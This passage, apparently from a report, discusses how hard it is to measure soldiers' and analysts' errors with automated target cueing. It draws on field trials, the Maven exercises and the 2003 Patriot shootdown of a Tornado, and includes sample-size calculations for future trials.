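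Yeh and colleagues' participants, half of them Army personnel, also often overlooked the rare nuclear device, but the researchers never varied how often it appeared, so the experiment couldn't show how much its rarity contributed to the misses. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* addresses prevalence more directly, examining how people's expectations about the number of explosive hazards affect their search in a simulated rescue mission.

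The experiments with soldiers and pilots by Graybeal, Gardony, and De Maio and Becker did not vary prevalence on its own, so they did not test the predictions that crews miss more targets as targets become rarer, that the absence of a cue does more harm when targets are rare, or that crews reject more correct cues after a long run of false ones. The work on imagery analysts by See and colleagues did not test these predictions either.

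A direct test with analysts would take a long time. If the software left 20% of targets unmarked and 2% of images contained a target, each analyst would have to search 5,000 images to see 20 unmarked targets. At ten seconds an image, that is about 14 hours, and adding an unaided baseline would double that time.

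## Field trials and operational records: how much they can show

Crews already spend long hours searching for rare targets in exercises and on operations, so using records of those searches might take less effort than running a long experiment. But the records mostly cover what people reported, so they tend to leave out omissions, targets that nobody reported.

### An ambush target that nobody saw

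One field case is often used in place of evidence about missed targets. It comes from the National Research Council's *Tactical Display for Soldiers* (1997), a review of helmet displays that the US Army was planning for its infantry. Squad and team leaders who had tried prototype equipment told the panel about an ambush in which they failed to see the target, although it appeared several times. They had moved farther back from the kill zone, the area where they meant to concentrate their fire, because they felt sure they could observe it. The panel suggested that the soldiers may have watched the kill zone so closely that they didn't notice a target passing outside it but within their field of view.

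Yeh and colleagues later retold the ambush as an example of cognitive tunnelling, and seem to attribute that explanation to the soldiers. The ambush can't show that a target cue caused the miss, because the equipment doesn't seem to have provided one. Yeh and colleagues' own nuclear device experiment is much better evidence that people overlook uncued targets.

Salter (1993), in *Soldier Integrated Protective Ensemble*, described the equipment and collected the opinions of the ten soldiers who tested it at Fort Benning, Georgia, in the autumn of 1992. They had helmet displays for night vision, three thermal rifle sights to share, squad radios and a few wearable computers with maps. Nothing on the equipment list marked targets automatically. The missed ambush target therefore doesn't belong in either error cell of the scoring table, because those cells apply only when software could have marked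 the target.

The closest thing to a target cue was an infrared laser. During a practice raid, a soldier with a thermal sight pointed it at targets so that others, who had only night vision, could aim at the same spot. A laser dot on the wrong object would have given the whole group a false cue, but Salter doesn't report whether this happened.

Salter also recorded the soldiers' comments on an ambush on 18 November, which may be the one the panel heard about. They complained that the opposing force had crept through the woods instead of using the road, and that it would have gone past them if not for someone who wasn't wearing the new equipment. One soldier kept hearing noises from the left when the enemy was supposed to be on the right. The radios were failing, and one leader had only a single soldier who could still transmit. Any of these problems could have contributed to a missed target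 without anyone's attention narrowing.

An earlier test in the trial did compare the new equipment with standard gear. Soldiers in foxholes watched a range for vehicles and people, and Salter reports how confident they felt. At night, without chemical protection, they rated their confidence at 4.1 out of 5 with the thermal sight and 2.8 with standard sights. By day, the ratings were 2.8 with the thermal sight and 4.6 with standard sights. But confidence is a poor substitute for a count of missed targets, and the ambush squad had moved back because it was confident.

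The National Research Council panel wanted later trials to include soldiers with their current equipment as a comparison. It also warned that timing how fast a soldier engages one target doesn't show whether the soldier has overlooked a more dangerous one.

### Maven in exercises and on operations

Far more people now use software that does mark targets. According to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026), every US combatant command uses the Maven Smart System to analyse intelligence and operational data. CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition* describes how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the system through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon.

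In the first exercise, in late 2020, an algorithm helped soldiers and Marines find an inflatable tank sitting in the open in satellite images of the corps's home base, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. Finding it showed the system could work, but one marked target can't show what people do when the software misses one. In a war, an inflatable tank would be a decoy, so marking it as a target would be a false cue.

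The most striking improvement since then is in speed. Republic World's *US Army’s Scarlet Dragon Experiments Revolutionize Targeting with Maven Smart System* reports that passing the target to a Marine missile system took more than 12 hours in the first exercise but later took less than a minute. The transfer time does not measure errors, because a false cue that an analyst has accepted can be passed on as quickly as a correct one.

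The available accuracy figures mostly describe the software alone. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that a week after combat trials began, an early algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy. That figure doesn't separate false cues from cue misses.

In later tests, the Maven software identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, while human analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps did so 84% of the time. Much of the software's training data came from deserts, and it did worse elsewhere.

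We can't work out from these two scores how well analysts do with Maven's help. Suppose the scores are the shares of targets found. If analysts reported everything that either they or the software found, and the two missed targets independently, they would find about 94% of the targets. If they looked only at the marks, they would find at most 60%. To find out which figure is closer, testers would have to score analysts with the marks on their screens, and score marked and unmarked targets separately.

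DVIDS's *The Brain of the Battlefield*, an Army account of the exercise WFX 26-03, describes Maven as a "digital spotter" that flags enemy vehicles in video and spares analysts hours of monitoring. An analyst watching during those hours might have noticed a vehicle that the software missed. The people running an exercise could still count missed vehicles, since they can know where every vehicle is.

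The US government may have better evidence than it has published. According to the trade publication MeriTalk, the inspectors general of the Pentagon and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency set out to assess how effectively the agency had integrated Maven into its imagery work and fielded it to the military. The final report, Department of War OIG's *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency’s Integration of Maven*, is classified. The public summary shows only that the report contains one recommendation, which remains open.

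The Army's headset and vehicle programmes provide even less evidence. After a 2022 test of the Integrated Visual Augmentation System, an infantry headset, the Army ordered a redesign to address the headset's physical effects on soldiers. Task & Purpose also reported plans for a better low-light sensor to help soldiers move and identify targets. Both changes could affect how many targets soldiers miss, but neither is evidence of how soldiers respond to a wrong cue. Target recognition for the Army's armoured vehicles was still being prepared for exercises in 2025, so the Army has had little time to build a record of its use.

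No public record of these systems appears to sort users' decisions by correct cues, false cues and cue misses. Reports from current wars don't provide this breakdown either. Israel and Ukraine have used AI-assisted targeting, but a strike on the wrong building could result from a false cue, an outdated address or a weapon that missed. Nobody can count such a strike as an error of commission until investigators establish the cause.

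### A wrong label on a friendly aircraft

Investigators did establish what happened in one air defence case. In March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. The British board of inquiry found that the Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The aircraft did not answer the battery's electronic identification signal, and the operators fired in what they believed was self-defence.

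The operators had about a minute to decide. The board thought that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. According to the board, Patriot crews trained to react quickly and to trust the system, and this crew's training had not focused on recognising false alarms. In 2005, a task force of the US Defense Science Board also found that operators had been trained to trust the software.

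This was an error of commission, since people accepted a wrong classification and acted on it. It is harder to tell whether they trusted the system too much, because even an ideal observer would need little evidence before firing if they thought a missile might be about to hit the battery. The missing identification reply may have looked like independent confirmation, although a friendly aircraft with faulty equipment would not reply either.

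We also can't calculate an error rate from the incident. That would require knowing how often the system misclassified friendly aircraft and how often operators rejected the wrong label, but a wrong label that an operator rejects doesn't lead to a board of inquiry.

### Targets that never enter the record

Omissions are even harder to find in operational records. If the software leaves a vehicle unmarked and the crew also misses the vehicle, there may be no entry to check later. False reports are easier to find because each one gives someone a place to inspect.

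Suppose an area contains 100 targets and the software marks 90 of them. Later checks confirm all 90, and the crew finds five of the other ten. The record now contains 95 known targets, so the software appears to have marked 95% of them. If the crew had searched less carefully and found only one of the ten, the record would contain 91 known targets, and the software's apparent rate would rise to 99%. In both cases, the record shows no omissions by the crew, because it doesn't include targets that both the software and the crew missed.

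Reviewers could search a sample of the unmarked imagery again, but the sample would have to be very large. If 2% of images contain a target and the software marks 90% of those targets, only about two in every 1,000 unmarked images contain a target, and the reviewers would miss some of those.

Using material whose target locations are already known is more practical. Evans and colleagues did this in their hospital study of mammograms. An imagery unit could likewise add recordings of known vehicles to its analysts' queue. Testers could study vehicle crews on a range and track the position of every target.

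Even a complete list of omissions wouldn't show how many the cues had caused, because operational records have no unaided baseline. Comparing results from before and after the software was introduced is a poor substitute, because the enemy, terrain, sensors and crew duties may also have changed.

A trial could avoid this problem by running the software for every crew but hiding its marks from a randomly chosen half of the crews. Testers would then know which targets the software missed in each group and could compare how often the two groups found them. A commander is unlikely to allow this in combat, but it should be possible in an exercise.

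Field trials have an advantage over laboratory studies because the crews are tired, uncomfortable and busy with real equipment. The National Research Council's *Situation Awareness*, a chapter of the same 1997 book, describes field testing as the most realistic kind of testing, but also the hardest to control and measure. It also warns that broad results such as kills and losses may not reveal a design's faults, partly because soldiers can make up for those faults with extra effort. For example, a crew could win an exercise despite missing half of the unmarked targets, if those targets happened not to affect the outcome.

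### Why ten cue misses are too few

A trial with perfect records may still be too small to estimate precisely how often a crew finds unmarked targets. With 100 targets and a cue hit rate of 90%, the software leaves ten unmarked. If the crew finds five of them, the best estimate of its success rate is 50%, but the exact binomial 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 81%. A crew would have about a 2.5% chance of finding five or more of the ten if its true rate were 19%, and about the same chance of finding five or fewer if it were 81%.

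The same trial is thus consistent with a crew that overlooks anywhere from one in five to four in five unmarked targets. A single missed target, as in the ambush, is even weaker evidence, because the interval for the rate at which the squad would find such targets runs from 0% to 97.5%.

Errors of commission are often easier to measure because false cues can be more common than cue misses. If the software also produced 50 false cues and the crew accepted ten, the estimated commission rate would be 20%, with an interval of about 10% to 34%.

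To estimate the success rate on unmarked targets to within 10 percentage points, the usual approximation for the number of cue misses is:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / 0.10²

Here p is the true success rate, and 1.96 is the value that corresponds to 95% confidence. When p is 0.5, which requires the largest sample, n is about 96. The exact method needs slightly more, 104. The total number of targets in the trial then depends on how good the software is:

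| Cue hit rate | Targets needed for about 104 cue misses |
|---|---|
| 80% | 520 |
| 90% | 1,040 |
| 95% | 2,080 |
| 99% | 10,400 |

Better software fails less often, which makes it harder to measure what crews do when it fails. Measuring the harm from the cues takes even more data, because the success rate of crews without cues is also uncertain. To estimate the difference between two separate groups of crews to within 10 percentage points, testers would need about 192 cue misses in each group if both success rates were near 50%. At a 90% cue hit rate, each group would have to face about 1,920 targets.

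These calculations are optimistic because they treat every unmarked target as an independent test. Careful crews will tend to find more of these targets than careless ones, and someone who spots one vehicle in a convoy will probably spot the rest. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of results from each crew and r is the correlation between them. With ten cue misses per crew and a correlation of 0.2, the multiplier is 2.8, which raises the requirement from 104 cue misses to about 291, or roughly 29 crews facing 100 targets each.

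Testers could save effort by showing the same ten unmarked targets to all 29 crews. They would get a good estimate of how often crews find those ten, but if most of them were tanks under trees, they would learn little about how often crews find unmarked tanks in a town.
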